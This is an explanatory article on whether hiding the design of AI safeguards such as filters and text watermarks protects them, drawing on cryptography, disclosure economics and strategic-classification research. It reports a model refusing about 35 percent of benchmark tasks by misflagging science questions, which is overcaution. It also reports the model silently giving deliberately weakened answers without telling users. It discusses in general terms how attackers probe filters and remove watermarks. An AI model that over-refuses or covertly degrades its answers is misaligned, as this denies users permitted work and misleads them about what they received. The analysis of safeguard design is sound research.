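# Does keeping an AI safeguard's identity secret protect it?

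## What can be kept secret about an AI safeguard

An AI safeguard is a technical measure that a developer adds to an AI system to prevent misuse or detect it afterwards. Filters inspect requests or answers and block, alter or reroute some of them. Watermarks are hidden signals in generated text, images, audio or video that a program called a detector can recognise. Developers seldom publish everything about their safeguards and often do not say which one is running. Mechanism secrecy means hiding which kind of safeguard a system uses or how it is designed.

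Developers have to decide what to publish. Hall, Mundahl and Park (2025), in *The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"*, note that sceptics of AI transparency expect it to harm trade secrets and the systems' security, while researchers and customers want enough detail to check what a company promises. Regulators need this detail too. Since 2 August 2026 the European Union's AI Act has required providers to mark AI-generated content, though systems already on the market have until 2 December to comply. The European Commission's voluntary *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* calls for machine-readable marks that are "effective, interoperable, robust and reliable" as far as technology allows. A regulator cannot judge whether a mark is robust without knowing whether it would survive once people worked out what it is.

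Users don't choose the safeguards they encounter. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raises the concern that press officers who use Claude, Anthropic's AI model, only to tidy or translate their own drafts could end up with an AI signature in the text. The concern is sound for translation, because the model chooses every word. Light proofreading adds so few of the model's words that a detector may find nothing.

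### How a filter and a watermark work

A typical filter is a classifier, a model trained on examples of permitted and forbidden requests. It scores each new request, and if the score is above a threshold set by the developer, the system refuses, changes its answer or passes the request to another model. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also blocks more innocent work. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes an example of innocent work being blocked. Evaluators running Agents' Last Exam, a test of long tasks, reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 refused about 35 percent of the tasks. It had flagged science questions as "cybersecurity or biology" and switched to the older Claude Opus 4.8 partway through.

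Text watermarks rely on the fact that language models write one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Either "overcast" or "grey" could come next, and the model normally uses a random number to choose between them. With a watermark, the choice depends instead on a secret key and the few preceding words. Readers don't notice the difference, but anyone who has the key can check whether the words in the text match the choices it would have produced.

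A simplified scheme makes the arithmetic plain. Suppose that at each step a key, combined with the preceding word, marks half of the vocabulary as favoured, and that the model leans towards favoured words wherever several would serve. The favoured half changes from step to step. A person writing without the key has a one-in-two chance of landing on a favoured word each time, so 200 words of ordinary text should contain about 100 of them. The standard deviation, which measures how far such a count usually strays by chance, is

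√(200 × ½ × ½) ≈ 7.1.

A text with 130 favoured words is therefore 30 / 7.1, or about 4.2, standard deviations above the expected count. Chance alone would produce a count that high in roughly one text in 75,000. Without the key, even an outsider who has the same 200 words and knows the exact rule cannot tell which words were favoured, and so cannot count them.

Detection is much more reliable on longer texts. Twenty-six favoured words out of 40 is the same proportion as 130 out of 200, but it is only 1.9 standard deviations above the average, and about 4 percent of ordinary texts would score at least as high. Whoever runs a detector must also decide what rate of false alarms to accept. At a target of 1 percent, the detector in this example would flag any 200-word text with at least 117 favoured words. OpenAI's figures for its own text watermark, textGrain, show the same effect of length.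 *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026) reports that at a 1 percent target, the detector found the mark in about 80 percent of 200-token passages on psychology and about 95 percent of 400-token ones.

This is a teaching example, and many deployed schemes do not split the vocabulary in half. In the general outline given by the AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, the key and the recent words determine a score for every candidate word, and sampling favours candidates with good scores. Claude's watermark is a version of SynthID-Text, a published Google DeepMind method. Anthropic says the watermark changes only the source of the randomness, so the model does not develop a lasting preference for "grey" over "overcast". Some stretches of real text cannot carry a watermark because, as with "2 + 2 =", there is only one right continuation.

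### Five separate secrets

"Keeping a safeguard secret" can mean at least five things, and a developer can keep any of them while giving up others.

| What is secret | For a watermark | For a filter |
|---|---|---|
| That a safeguard exists | Readers do not know that the text carries a mark | Users do not know that anything inspects their requests |
| Which kind it is | The signal could lie in word choice, in punctuation or elsewhere | It could be a trained classifier, a list of rules or a second language model |
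| Its key or parameters | The key that fixes the favoured words | The classifier's trained weights and its threshold |
| Access to its detector | Outsiders cannot run the detector on texts of their choice | Outsiders cannot submit requests and see the decisions |
| Whether it acted on a given request | The user cannot tell whether this passage carries a mark | The user cannot tell whether the filter touched this answer |

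The text watermarks of 2026 are only partly disclosed. Anthropic and OpenAI have both announced that their marks exist. Anthropic has named its method, and OpenAI has described textGrain as a statistical signal in word choice and plans to release the technology as open source. Both companies restrict access to their text detectors. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* describes a private preview for eligible organisations such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and OpenAI approves applicants case by case. But OpenAI lets anyone check images and audio for its marks, using the public tool it introduced in *Advancing content provenance for a safer, more transparent AI ecosystem* (2026).

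Companies sometimes restrict access to a detector for reasons other than security. Rijo reports that OpenAI's stated reason for keeping its text detector off the public web was "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives", which is a concern about people trusting a wrong result. Whatever the motive, access affects security. Query access is the ability to submit inputs to a detector or filter and see its decisions, and a user can learn a little from each decision about what the safeguard responds to. A company can withhold query access to a watermark detector, but it can hardly do so for a filter on a public chatbot, because every user sends requests to the filter and a visible refusal reveals its decision.

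To close that channel, a developer has to hide whether the filter acted. Anthropic tried this in June 2026. Fable 5's filters for cybersecurity and biology sent requests to a less powerful model and notified the user. For requests about building frontier AI systems, Fable 5 instead gave a deliberately weakened answer without notifying the user. The system card, the technical document that Anthropic published about the model, described this safeguard as "not visible to the user" (quoted in Fortune, 2026). Anthropic had therefore disclosed that the safeguard existed, in a document few users read, but kept secret whether it had acted on any particular answer. After an outcry, Anthropic promised in a statement to Wired to make the safeguard visible and apologised for "the wrong tradeoff". Willison (2026) reproduced the statement on 11 June in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’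 AI Researchers Using Claude*.

Visibility also depends on where a person looks. In the Agents' Last Exam runs, a separate log event recorded the switch to Opus 4.8, but the response did not, so someone reading only the answers could have attributed one model's answers to another.

### Kerckhoffs's principle and Shannon's maxim

The argument about hidden designs is much older than AI. In 1883 Auguste Kerckhoffs published *La Cryptographie Militaire*, an article on ciphers for the military telegraph, with six rules for a good system. In the English translation in *Kerckhoffs' Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), the second rule is that the system "must not require secrecy" and that the enemy can steal it without causing trouble. The third is that correspondents must be able to remember the key without notes and change it easily. Cryptographers now state the second rule as Kerckhoffs's principle: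 a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is known. A key is a short secret value that its owner can replace without redesigning the system, so a leaked key is much easier to recover from than a leaked design.

The principle does not require anyone to publish the method. Petitcolas points out that designers only need to assume it is public while they are creating it.

Claude Shannon's *Communication Theory of Secrecy Systems* (1949) stated the same idea as "the enemy knows the system being used", which cryptographers call Shannon's maxim. Shannon expected readers to find this assumption unrealistic, since codebreakers often do not know which system they face, and offered two replies.

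One view is that ignorance of the system can be treated as part of the key. A codebreaker who does not know which of three types of cipher produced a message can regard all three as one larger system, in which the first part of the key names the type. If each type has about the same number of keys, hiding the type roughly triples the possibilities, while adding two binary digits to the key would quadruple them. By this measure, concealing a choice among a few known designs adds some security, but less than a slightly longer key would.

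Shannon's first reply works only if the codebreaker can list the candidates, and nobody can list an entirely new design. His second reply, which covers this case, is that assuming the enemy knows the system is pessimistic and therefore safe. The assumption is also "in the long run realistic", because one must expect the enemy to discover the system eventually.

People who quote the maxim tend to overstate how clearly it applies to AI safeguards. Shannon set aside what he called concealment systems, such as invisible ink or a message hidden in innocent text, as "primarily a psychological problem", and a text watermark looks more like one of those than like a cipher. Filters also fit the maxim badly, because much of what a filter's owner would like to hide is in its trained weights. Replacing those means training again, whereas a watermark's owner can generate a new key in a moment. The maxim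 is still a sound rule for designers, but it takes proofs and experiments to determine whether a given watermark or filter can meet it.

### Relying on obscurity and adding it

Security through obscurity means relying on a hidden design for protection, so that the defence fails when the design is known. Hall and colleagues distinguish this from using secrecy as an additional protection. They call the idea that hiding a system helps to protect it "in a technical sense *correct*", because if engineers build in the best measures they have and then keep quiet about them, attackers must first find out how the system works. The security community objects to obscurity as the main protection and to the false sense of safety that comes with it.

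The security researcher Steven Bellovin gave much the same advice in a remark that appears in Citizendium's *Kerckhoffs' Principle*. He said designers should assume that opponents know the system in detail. Once they have done so, there is nothing wrong with also trying to keep it secret, because secrecy is one more hurdle for opponents. His example was Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. British codebreakers did not know how the keyboard connected to the rotors, a fixed part of the design that was separate from the key. This delayed them for a time, but they still broke Enigma.

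Safeguards can be sorted by whether they would still work if their design were published. The watermark in the worked example would, at least as far as the count of favoured words goes, because a reader who knows the rule but lacks the key still cannot tell which words are favoured. A filter that blocked requests by matching a fixed list of phrases would fail, because the list is its only protection.

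Secrecy has drawbacks even when it is only an extra layer of protection. Bellovin and Bush (2002) argued in *Security Through Obscurity Considered Dangerous* that hiding weaknesses makes them less likely to be repaired and more likely to be exploited. They were writing about hiding known flaws, which is narrower than declining to name a watermark. The two are hard to separate in practice, though, because outsiders who do not know what a safeguard is cannot easily look for its flaws.

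### What attackers know, and what counts as protection

Researchers measure the value of secrecy by varying what attackers know. In the black-box setting, the attacker is not told which mechanism is in use. In the beige-box setting, the attacker knows the mechanism but not its key or exact parameters. The names come from a 2024 contest at NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference, which its organisers describe in *A Technical Report on “Erasing the Invisible”*. Entrants tried to disrupt the watermarks in images while preserving image quality. Only the beige-box images came with labels naming the watermarking method.

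Elsewhere in AI research, "black-box" often means only that a person can see a model's inputs and outputs but not its internals. This is separate from whether an attacker knows which safeguard is in use. An attacker may know which watermark a company uses but have no detector to test attacks against, or may have unlimited use of a detector without knowing what it looks for. Neither of the contest's two settings covers the first of the five secrets, whether a safeguard is present at all, because every entrant knew that the images carried a watermark. In a third arrangement, the adaptive test, the attacker not only knows the defence but designs the attack for it.

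Secrecy protects a safeguard if it makes attacks require more money, computing time, skill or queries, delays them, or causes fewer of them to succeed. Shannon used a related measure for ciphers, the work needed to solve them. In his discussion of "practical secrecy", he noted that two ciphers may both be solvable from the same amount of intercepted text but take very different amounts of work. Delay gives a developer time to change the safeguard, but it helps little if no replacement is ready. What counts as a successful attack depends on the safeguard. For an image watermark, the attacker must make the watermark undetectable while keeping the image usable, because a usable image is what the attacker wants.

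All three measures require comparing how attackers who know the design and attackers who do not perform against the same safeguard. A high failure rate among uninformed attackers does not show that secrecy stopped them, because they might have failed just as often if they had known the design.

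## General models of when hiding a defence helps

### Why a design makes a poor secret

Kerckhoffs's principle is to rely on keeping a key secret rather than a design, partly because keys are easier to replace. If a watermark key leaks, the developer can switch to a new one within minutes. The leak then affects only text already in circulation, where anyone with the old key can still recognise the mark. Replacing a secret design means inventing and testing a new watermark and building a new detector.

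Designs are also more likely to leak than keys. A key can be kept on a single well-guarded server, while the people who built and tested the watermark all know how it works and take that knowledge with them when they change jobs.

Running a design also exposes it. Computers store both keys and programs as strings of bits, but the computer scientist Dusko Pavlovic argues in *Gaming security by obscurity* (2011) that programs are much harder to hide. An encrypted key only has to stay unreadable, while a disguised program has to stay unreadable and still run. For example, every DVD had to carry the key that unlocked it, or no player could have played it, so the protection depended on people not knowing where to look. Programmers who wanted to watch DVDs on Linux computers worked out where to look.

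That argument is strongest for software that people have on their own machines. When a filter or watermark runs on a developer's servers, outsiders don't receive its code and have to infer the design from its behaviour.

### What a hidden choice is worth in bits

Shannon counted a hidden design as part of the key, which lets us measure the secret in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of possibilities. Suppose a developer picks one of eight published watermarking schemes at random and does not say which. Since 2³ = 8, the choice hides 3 bits, compared with 128 bits for a 128-bit key.

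An attacker who tries the eight schemes in turn is as likely to hit the right one first as last, so the search takes on average

(1 + 2 + … + 8) / 8 = 4.5 attempts.

Guessing the key would take about 1.7 × 10³⁸ attempts on average. A machine making a trillion guesses a second would need roughly five billion billion years.

A secret choice among eight schemes hides at most three bits of information, and developers do not choose at random. If attackers think there is an even chance that a company uses the best-known scheme, and consider the other seven equally likely, the choice hides only about 2.4 bits and attackers need an average of three attempts to find the right scheme. Clues in the outputs can reduce the uncertainty further, and researchers have measured how accurately a program can identify a safeguard from them. If one attack works against several of the schemes, the attacker does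 not need to know which of those is running.

The calculation doesn't work for an unpublished scheme, because attackers cannot list it among the candidates. The scheme might stay secret for years, or only until an employee reveals it. It has also had no outside testing, and an attacker may find a weakness by chance without understanding the design.

The average of 4.5 also assumes that attackers can try as often as they like and can tell when they have succeeded. Someone without access to a watermark's detector can't tell whether an attempt has worked. If one wrong guess closes the attacker's account, those three bits leave a one-in-eight chance of success, which might deter many people. The value of a small secret therefore depends a great deal on the conditions of the attack.

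### Swire's conditions

*A Model for When Disclosure Helps Security* (2004), by the law professor Peter Swire, starts from two slogans that cannot both be right everywhere. Computer security experts say there is no security through obscurity, while a Second World War slogan warned that loose lips sink ships. Swire's model compares how much a disclosure would help attackers with how much it would help defenders. Open-source programmers assume that it helps defenders a lot and attackers very little, and military planners assume the opposite.

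How much hiding a defence helps depends largely on whether the attack is the first. A hidden tripwire may well catch a burglar who comes once, but a burglar who can come back every night will soon learn where the tripwires are. Swire argued that firewalls, mass-market software and encryption all fall into the second case, because attackers can easily probe them again and again. Defending the paper on the Full Disclosure mailing list, Swire (2004) named three features that often set computer security apart from physical security: attacks are numerous, attackers learn from each one, and attackers communicate with each other. It also matters whether the defender can change the defence before the next attempt, since a change makes some of what attackers have learned out of date.

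Sharing matters even in the example of the eight schemes. A person who may try only two schemes has a one-in-four chance of finding the right one, but four such people who divide the list and share their results are certain to find it.

Two uses of the same technology can differ greatly in how well they meet the conditions. For example, one hypothetical filter screens messages to a public chatbot, while another screens requests to copy a model's trained weights out of a company's servers, which hardly anyone tries to do.

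| Condition | Filter on a public chatbot | Filter on exports of model weights |
|---|---|---|
| How often attackers can try | Millions of people can send messages all day | A few insiders might try once |
| How much they learn | Every visible refusal reveals a decision | A failed attempt may bring only an investigation |
| Whether they share it | They can post what they find online | Sharing it would mean confessing |
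| Whether the defender can change the defence | Yes, but retraining takes time and may block more innocent requests | Yes, and few legitimate users would notice |

Hiding the design of the chatbot filter delays attackers, perhaps only briefly. Hiding the export filter's design could give lasting protection, as long as nobody can practise the attack elsewhere. If the company used the same classifier in a public product, outsiders could study it there.

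The security researcher Dave Aitel (2004) objected to Swire's reasoning on the same mailing list, writing that an attacker can run a program as many times as necessary. Swire replied that this isn't true when the software runs on somebody else's system and the attacker doesn't have continuous access to it. Filters on AI services do run on somebody else's system, and the developer can partly control how many attempts an attacker gets by counting them, slowing them down and suspending accounts. But a free public service gives so many people access that Aitel's objection still mostly applies.

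Swire allowed an exception for surveillance. Shostack + Friends' *Swire on Disclosure* (2004), a security blog's notes on the draft, highlights his point that secrecy helps an eavesdropper a great deal. People who do not know they are being overheard learn nothing from it. By the same reasoning, a filter that quietly alerts a human reviewer reveals less than one that refuses. The blog also points out the model's main limitation, that it ranks each factor as high or low without attaching numbers. A developer can therefore use it to judge whether a condition favours secrecy, but not to estimate how many weeks of protection to expect.

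Swire also argued that disclosure helps defenders most when many third parties use the same defence and nobody can reach them privately or order them to update. This common reason for publishing flaws is weaker for a company that runs its own filter, because it can update the filter centrally, but it applies fully to a watermark that dozens of companies have built into their products. *A Theory of Disclosure for Security and Competitive Reasons* distinguishes hiding information from attackers from hiding it from competitors, and a developer may be doing only the latter.

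### Anderson's symmetry between attack and defence

Swire's conditions concern attackers' opportunities, but openness also gives defenders opportunities. In 2002 Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge, proved that under certain assumptions the two effects cancel out. His paper, *Security in Open versus Closed Systems*, starts from a standard result about software testing. Testers find the most obvious flaws first and the obscure ones much later. After t hours of testing and repair, the chance that the next test causes a failure is about K/t, where K reflects the code's initial quality, so doubling the testing time halves that chance.

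Now suppose that hiding the design makes every flaw λ times harder to find. If the defenders had spent their t hours with full knowledge of the design, attackers working blind would cause failures at a rate of only K/(λt), and secrecy would pay. But if the defenders' testers also work blind, their t hours achieve only as much as t/λ hours of informed testing. The two effects cancel:

K / (λ × t/λ) = K/t.

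Attackers find flaws more slowly, but there are more flaws left for them to find.

Anderson argued that outsiders soon do most of the testing, even though a company's own testers know the design. Fifty insiders who each work a hundred times as efficiently as an outsider do as much testing as 5,000 outsiders, but a large commercial product may have tens of thousands of people trying it before release.

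Anderson claimed that open and closed systems are equally safe only under ideal conditions, not in practice. A later paper, *Open and Closed Systems are Equivalent (that is, in an ideal world)*, lists those conditions. There must be enough flaws for statistics to work, the flaws must be independent of one another, people must find them at random, and the vendor must fix each one as soon as somebody finds it. The theorem is useful because people can look for a real difference between open and closed systems in whichever assumption fails.

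Several assumptions behind these models fail for AI filters. The outsiders who test commercial software before release report what they find, but someone who gets a forbidden answer out of a chatbot may prefer to keep the method secret. Their effort then helps only the attackers. Repairs are slow even for ordinary software. Anderson cites a study in which IBM fixed mainframe bugs the eighth time customers reported them, and recalls giving one vendor nine months' notice of a flaw, which the vendor spent arguing internally about which department was to blame.

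Flaws can also be related, and obscurity is most misleading when they are. Banks protect the PINs for cash machines with special cryptographic processors. These had existed for some 20 years, and few people outside the payment industry had taken an interest in their design, when researchers published the first attacks in late 2000. Many more followed quickly and, in Anderson's judgement, left the technology "largely ineffective". The long period without published attacks was weak evidence of the processors' strength, because hardly anyone competent had been trying to break them. A lack of known failures in an undisclosed AI filter may be weak evidence for the same reason.

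*Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compares attacks on flaws in ordinary software that became public immediately with attacks on flaws disclosed in a more limited way. Full disclosure made attacks begin sooner, spread faster and reach more targets. In a post on an LSE blog, the researchers add that the total number of attacks was about the same, because attacks on fully disclosed flaws also ended sooner. They think disclosure led defenders to put countermeasures in place sooner. This result is close to Anderson's symmetry, but it depends on a countermeasure being available.

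### Pavlovic's game of incomplete information

Swire and Anderson both ask what attackers learn about the defence, whereas Pavlovic asks what the defender can learn about the attackers. He uses game theory's distinction between imperfect and incomplete information. In a game of imperfect information, such as an idealised game of poker, players know how the others play but cannot see their cards. In a game of incomplete information, they also do not know one another's habits and aims. Kerckhoffs's principle treats security as the first kind of game, in which the attacker knows the design but not the key. Pavlovic thinks real security is the second kind, and that each side can gain by studying its opponent and concealing its own methods.

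He illustrates this with a toy war between two territories with equal forces and borders of equal length. Each player can see the enemy's next move only in places that lie between points the player already controls. A defender who holds a compact round fortress sees almost nothing, while the attacker surrounds it, watches for the weakest spot and pushes there until the fortress eventually falls. If the defender gives up a little ground, the attacker moves into view, and the defender learns where the next push will come and can contain it. The defender wins this way if they have enough territory initially.

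Companies can do something similar with a hosted filter. They see every request, including the failed ones, and can look for patterns across accounts before deciding what to block. If they immediately refuse everything suspicious, attackers learn what the filter detects, and the companies may lose the chance to watch them.

The game offers only weak support for mechanism secrecy, though. The defender wins by gathering information about the attacker, and the game doesn't test whether hiding the design would help. Pavlovic infers from the first benefit that it would, but says this still needs confirming. He also admits that his attacker is unrealistic because it takes every bait. Real attackers can split their work among many accounts or practise on a similar model elsewhere. A company that profiles its users will also sometimes mistake an innocent person for an attacker, a danger Pavlovic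 compares to autoimmune disease.

### The price of opacity

Innocent people matter for another reason. They also have to deal with a rule they cannot see, and their wrong guesses can make a hidden classifier less accurate than a public one. Ghalme, Nair and colleagues (2021), in *Strategic Classification in the Dark*, studied this with the example of a bank that decides on loans. Applicants can change some of the facts the bank looks at, for example by opening more credit cards, but doing so costs them something. The researchers compare the bank's error rate when applicants know the rule with its error rate when they have to estimate it from other people's results. They call the difference the price of opacity:

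price of opacity = error with a hidden rule − error with a public rule.

A positive price means that the bank would make fewer mistakes if it published the rule.

A simplified version of one of their examples shows how much harm secrecy can do. Each applicant has a single score, and only those who start at 0 or above will repay. Applicants can raise their scores, but the loan isn't worth the effort of raising a score by more than 2 points. Knowing this, the bank sets its cut-off at 2. If the cut-off is public, everyone who will repay raises their score to at least 2 if it isn't there already, nobody else does, and the bank makes no mistakes.

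Suppose instead that the bank hides the cut-off and applicants estimate it at 1.9. Good applicants who start below 1.9 climb to 1.9 and stop, and those who start between 1.9 and 2 think they are already safe. The bank rejects both groups. If scores follow a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, these groups make up about 48 percent of all applicants, even though only about 0.6 percent start between the estimated and real cut-offs. An estimate of 2.1 does far less harm, because only good applicants who start below 0.1, about 4 percent of the total, wrongly give up.

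The damage is so large because people who adjust their scores gather right at the cutoff, where a small misjudgement matters most. In Ghalme and colleagues' simulation of this kind, secrecy raised the error rate by about 50 percentage points when applicants had seen only a few examples. The increase levelled off at about 30 points once they had seen around 100, although their estimates of the rule were by then nearly perfect. With about 20,000 real loan requests from the lending site Prosper, the increase was around 9 points when applicants had few examples, and still about 4 points when each had 4,096.

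They also prove when the price must be positive. Call the people whose result depends on whether the rule is public "affected". All of them would get the loan under a public rule and fail to get it under a hidden one. Secrecy therefore adds an error for each affected person who deserved the loan and removes one for each who did not:

price of opacity = share affected and deserving − share affected and undeserving.

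Under a public rule, the bank would misjudge every undeserving person in this group, so their share of the population cannot exceed that rule's error rate. If the whole group's share is more than twice that error rate, the deserving must outnumber the undeserving, and secrecy must make the bank less accurate.

That formula also implies that if only malicious users adjusted their requests to suit a filter, the price of opacity could never be positive, meaning that hiding the rule would not make the filter less accurate. Someone seeking help with a cyberattack should be refused, so the filter's owner benefits when a hidden rule makes that person guess wrongly. Ghalme and colleagues did find a negative price in one of their simulations. But honest users adjust their requests too. A chemistry teacher whose question trips a filter may try rewording it and, without knowing what set the filter off,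 may make matters worse or give up. The price of opacity for a filter therefore depends on the mix of honest and malicious users near its threshold, which cannot be determined from the loan data.

Other assumptions fit malicious users less well. In the model, all applicants face the same costs, which the bank knows, and they learn about the rule from a random sample of past decisions. Attackers on a chatbot can choose their own test questions and try again after each refusal, and some will spend far more than others. The bank also designs its rule as though applicants could see it, without correcting for their bad guesses. A developer who studied how people respond to a filter could do better, and the researchers show that a bank could again learn a good rule if it could predict applicants' guesses.

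A later paper, Geary and Gouk's *Strategic Classification with Randomised Classifiers* (2025), simulated people learning about a hidden classifier by sharing their results, 5 percent of which were reported wrongly. On data about credit card fraud, hiding a fixed classifier worked well at first, but the benefit was gone by the time people had pooled 100 results, as Swire's conditions on learning and sharing would predict. The paper also tested publishing two classifiers and choosing between them at random for each decision. For some people, fooling either one was worth the effort but fooling both was not, and knowing the arrangement did not help them. The largest gains in accuracy over the best single public classifier ranged from 0.08 to 0.15 across three datasets, though randomising helped only when cheating was neither very easy nor very hard.

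This idea does not carry over easily to a chatbot. Each person in the simulation gets one decision, while a chatbot user whose request fails can send it again and may get the more lenient classifier. Randomness would protect the chatbot only if the developer limited repeat attempts or chose the classifier only once for each user.

Secrecy can also hurt when the classifier keeps changing. *Should Decision-Makers Reveal Classifiers in Online Strategic Classification?* (2025) models people who cannot see the current rule and respond to a weighted average of past ones. Hiding the rule raises the worst-case limit on the decision-maker's mistakes, in one version by a factor of 1/(1 − γ), where a γ closer to 1 means that people give more weight to old rules. At γ = 0.9, the limit is ten times as high. Actual mistakes may be fewer, but the result complicates the advice to keep changing a hidden defence,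 because frequent changes confuse honest users as well as attackers.

### Carrying security's norms over to AI

Hall and colleagues base their case for transparency more on experience than on models. Over several decades, security researchers came to expect designers to state which threats a system does and does not cover, and learned to welcome outsiders who look for flaws. The usual procedure, coordinated disclosure, is to report a flaw privately, give the owner time to fix it and then publish. Hall and colleagues want AI developers to adopt similar habits, partly because the public cannot judge AI systems for itself and often cannot avoid them.

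Their main historical example is anonymisation. Companies and public bodies once released "anonymised" records, including Netflix viewing histories, believing that removing names protected the people in them. Doubts about this had circulated for years, but practice changed only after researchers publicly re-identified people in the data. The same line of research led to differential privacy, a mathematical framework for reasoning about how much a dataset reveals about any one person. Open criticism showed organisations that they should stop trusting the old technique, though it did not make that technique any safer. A developer with a weak filter also needs to know that it shouldn't be trusted.

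Hall and colleagues concede that AI differs from ordinary software in some ways that affect whether secrecy helps. People game a measure once they know that decisions depend on it, so publishing exactly what a classifier rewards can make the classifier less useful. Hall and colleagues know of no good parallel to this problem in security research.

A harder objection is that coordinated disclosure assumes a fix will exist by the time the flaw becomes public. Hall and colleagues briefly mention Sam Marks's suggestion that biosecurity may be a better model for AI than computer security, since flaws in both AI and biosecurity are hard to fix. A programmer can often correct a faulty line of code, but a machine-learning filter may have learned a poor boundary between safe and dangerous requests, with no single line to correct. Training the filter on the published attack may stop that attack but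 not close variants, or it may make the filter block more innocent requests.

Anderson gives an example of why fixing flaws one at a time can be hopeless. A system has a million flaws, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. An attacker needs about 1,000 hours to find one. A defender who tests for a million hours will find about 1,000 flaws, so the chance that they include the attacker's is roughly one in a thousand. A filter that has to judge every possible way of phrasing a request may have much the same problem.

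This is a good reason to hold back a working attack until a remedy exists. It is a much weaker reason to hide what kind of filter is running or how often it fails, because attackers can find the flaw for themselves. Besides retraining, developers can lower the filter's threshold, add a second filter behind it or restrict which accounts may ask about a sensitive subject, though each of these hinders some legitimate work. All these remedies require control of the running system. If a developer has released a model and its filter for download, people can keep using the old copies even after the developer fixes the flaw.

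## Proofs about watermarks and filters whose design is public

Swire and Anderson asked how much a published design helps attackers. For some watermarks, cryptographers have proved that knowing the design gives attackers no useful help in detecting the mark. They have also proved that attackers can do certain other tasks without knowing the design. Both kinds of proof limit how much keeping the design secret can help.

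### A warden who knows the method

The proofs began in steganography, the practice of hiding a message inside ordinary-looking material. In 1983 the cryptographer Gustavus Simmons illustrated the problem with two prisoners planning an escape. They may write to each other, but the warden reads every letter and will separate them if he finds a hidden message.

Cachin (2000), in *An Information-Theoretic Model for Steganography*, assumed that the warden knows everything about the prisoners' method except their shared key. His task is then statistical. He has to decide whether a letter came from the distribution of ordinary letters, C, or from the distribution of letters with something hidden in them, S. Cachin measured the difference between the two by their relative entropy:

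D = Σ P_C(x) × log₂ [P_C(x) / P_S(x)].

The sum runs over every possible letter x, and P_C(x) and P_S(x) are the probabilities of that letter under each distribution. If D is zero, the distributions are identical and the warden can only guess, however well he understands the method.

A small difference still matters if the prisoners write often. Suppose that half of ordinary letters end with an exclamation mark, but 60 percent of letters with hidden messages do. D is only about 0.03 bits per letter. A warden who knows the method can count exclamation marks. If he accepts about a 5 percent risk of accusing innocent prisoners, he will fail to detect the hidden messages 83 percent of the time after ten letters, but less than 1 percent of the time after 400.

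Cachin warned that the result is only as reliable as the model of ordinary letters. For example, an encrypted message that looks like random digits is perfectly hidden among random digits, but no warden would let prisoners exchange pages of random digits.

Identical distributions are hard to achieve, so Hopper, Langford and von Ahn set a more practical standard in *Provably Secure Steganography* (2002). Their warden has limited computing time, but he can collect as many ordinary letters as he likes and even choose the messages for the prisoners to hide. The method is secure if his chance of telling whether letters contain hidden messages is still at most negligibly better than guessing. They proved that secure methods exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of cryptography depends on such functions. A later version of the paper adds that secure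 steganography is impossible without them.

Other researchers had already published a hiding method very close to this one. Hopper and colleagues added the proof that a warden who had read about the method would gain nothing. The proof requires that the letters vary enough that no possible next passage ever has a probability of one half or more, and that the sender can draw fresh, independent samples of ordinary writing. Hopper and colleagues note that a human writer may not be able to draw such samples, and that a real warden would take advantage of this.

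### Watermarks that nobody can see without the key

A language model meets the second condition much better than a person does, because it can answer the same prompt afresh as often as its owner wants. Christ, Gunn and Zamir (2023), in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models*, used this to define a watermark that outsiders cannot notice. Their outsider can send a model any prompts, read the answers and choose further prompts in response. The outsider also has the original, unmarked model, can see the probability it gives to each possible next token, and knows how the watermark works. The watermark is undetectable if, for every efficient test the outsider might run, the difference

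| P(test reports a mark, on the marked model) − P(test reports a mark, on the original) |

is negligible. This means that, as the key gets longer, the difference shrinks faster than one divided by any fixed power of the key's length.

A simplified scheme from the paper shows how a public design can achieve this. The key assigns the results of ten coin tosses to every possible answer, and nobody can work out those results without it. The model drafts answers until it finds one with ten heads, and returns that one. The detector uses the key to check the tosses for any text it receives. It recognises every marked answer, and by chance it also flags one in 2¹⁰ = 1,024 texts written without the key.

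To an outsider, the coin tosses look unrelated to the wording. Choosing the first draft with ten heads is therefore like choosing a draft at random, so the answers follow the model's usual distribution.

This only works if the model has a great many answers to choose from. Asked for the capital of France, it might have three likely wordings. If one of them happened to have ten heads, the model would return it every time, and anyone who repeated the question would notice. Christ and colleagues therefore measure how much randomness went into a particular answer, which they call its empirical entropy:

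empirical entropy = −log₂ P(the model gives this answer).

An answer that the model had a one-in-1,024 chance of giving has 10 bits of randomness. The paper's main scheme tracks this figure as the model writes. It does not change how tokens are chosen until enough randomness has built up, then uses the text so far and the key to steer the choice of later tokens. Predictable answers therefore stay unmarked, and the researchers prove that every undetectable watermark has this limitation.

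The main scheme is also sound, meaning that text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of setting off the detector. But the proof guarantees detection only for long texts. It covers an answer of L tokens once the answer's empirical entropy reaches about λ√L bits, where λ is the length of the key. If each token contributes one bit, L must be at least λ², which is about 16,000 tokens for a 128-bit key, ignoring a constant factor in the theorem. Detection may still work on much shorter texts.

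A developer with an undetectable watermark can publish the design and still hide whether a given model marks its text and whether a given passage carries the mark, as long as the key stays secret. Hiding the design too would help only if the cryptographic assumption were false or the developer had made a mistake in building the system. The developer could also publish the key without making the text noticeably worse, but anyone could then run the detector. Many practical watermarks don't meet the definition of undetectable, and only experiments can show how visible they are.

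### Marks that survive editing

A hidden mark can still be easy to remove. In the coin-toss scheme, changing one word produces a different text with ten new tosses, which almost certainly removes the mark. The main scheme can recognise an unbroken extract from a marked answer, but Christ and colleagues acknowledge that simple attacks defeat it.

Engineers usually protect messages from damage with an error-correcting code. The simplest kind repeats each digit three times, so a reader who receives 101 can guess that the sender meant 111. But repetition is easy to spot, which makes it useless for a hidden mark. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, built codes whose strings look random to anyone without the key, but which a decoder with the key can recognise even after considerable damage.

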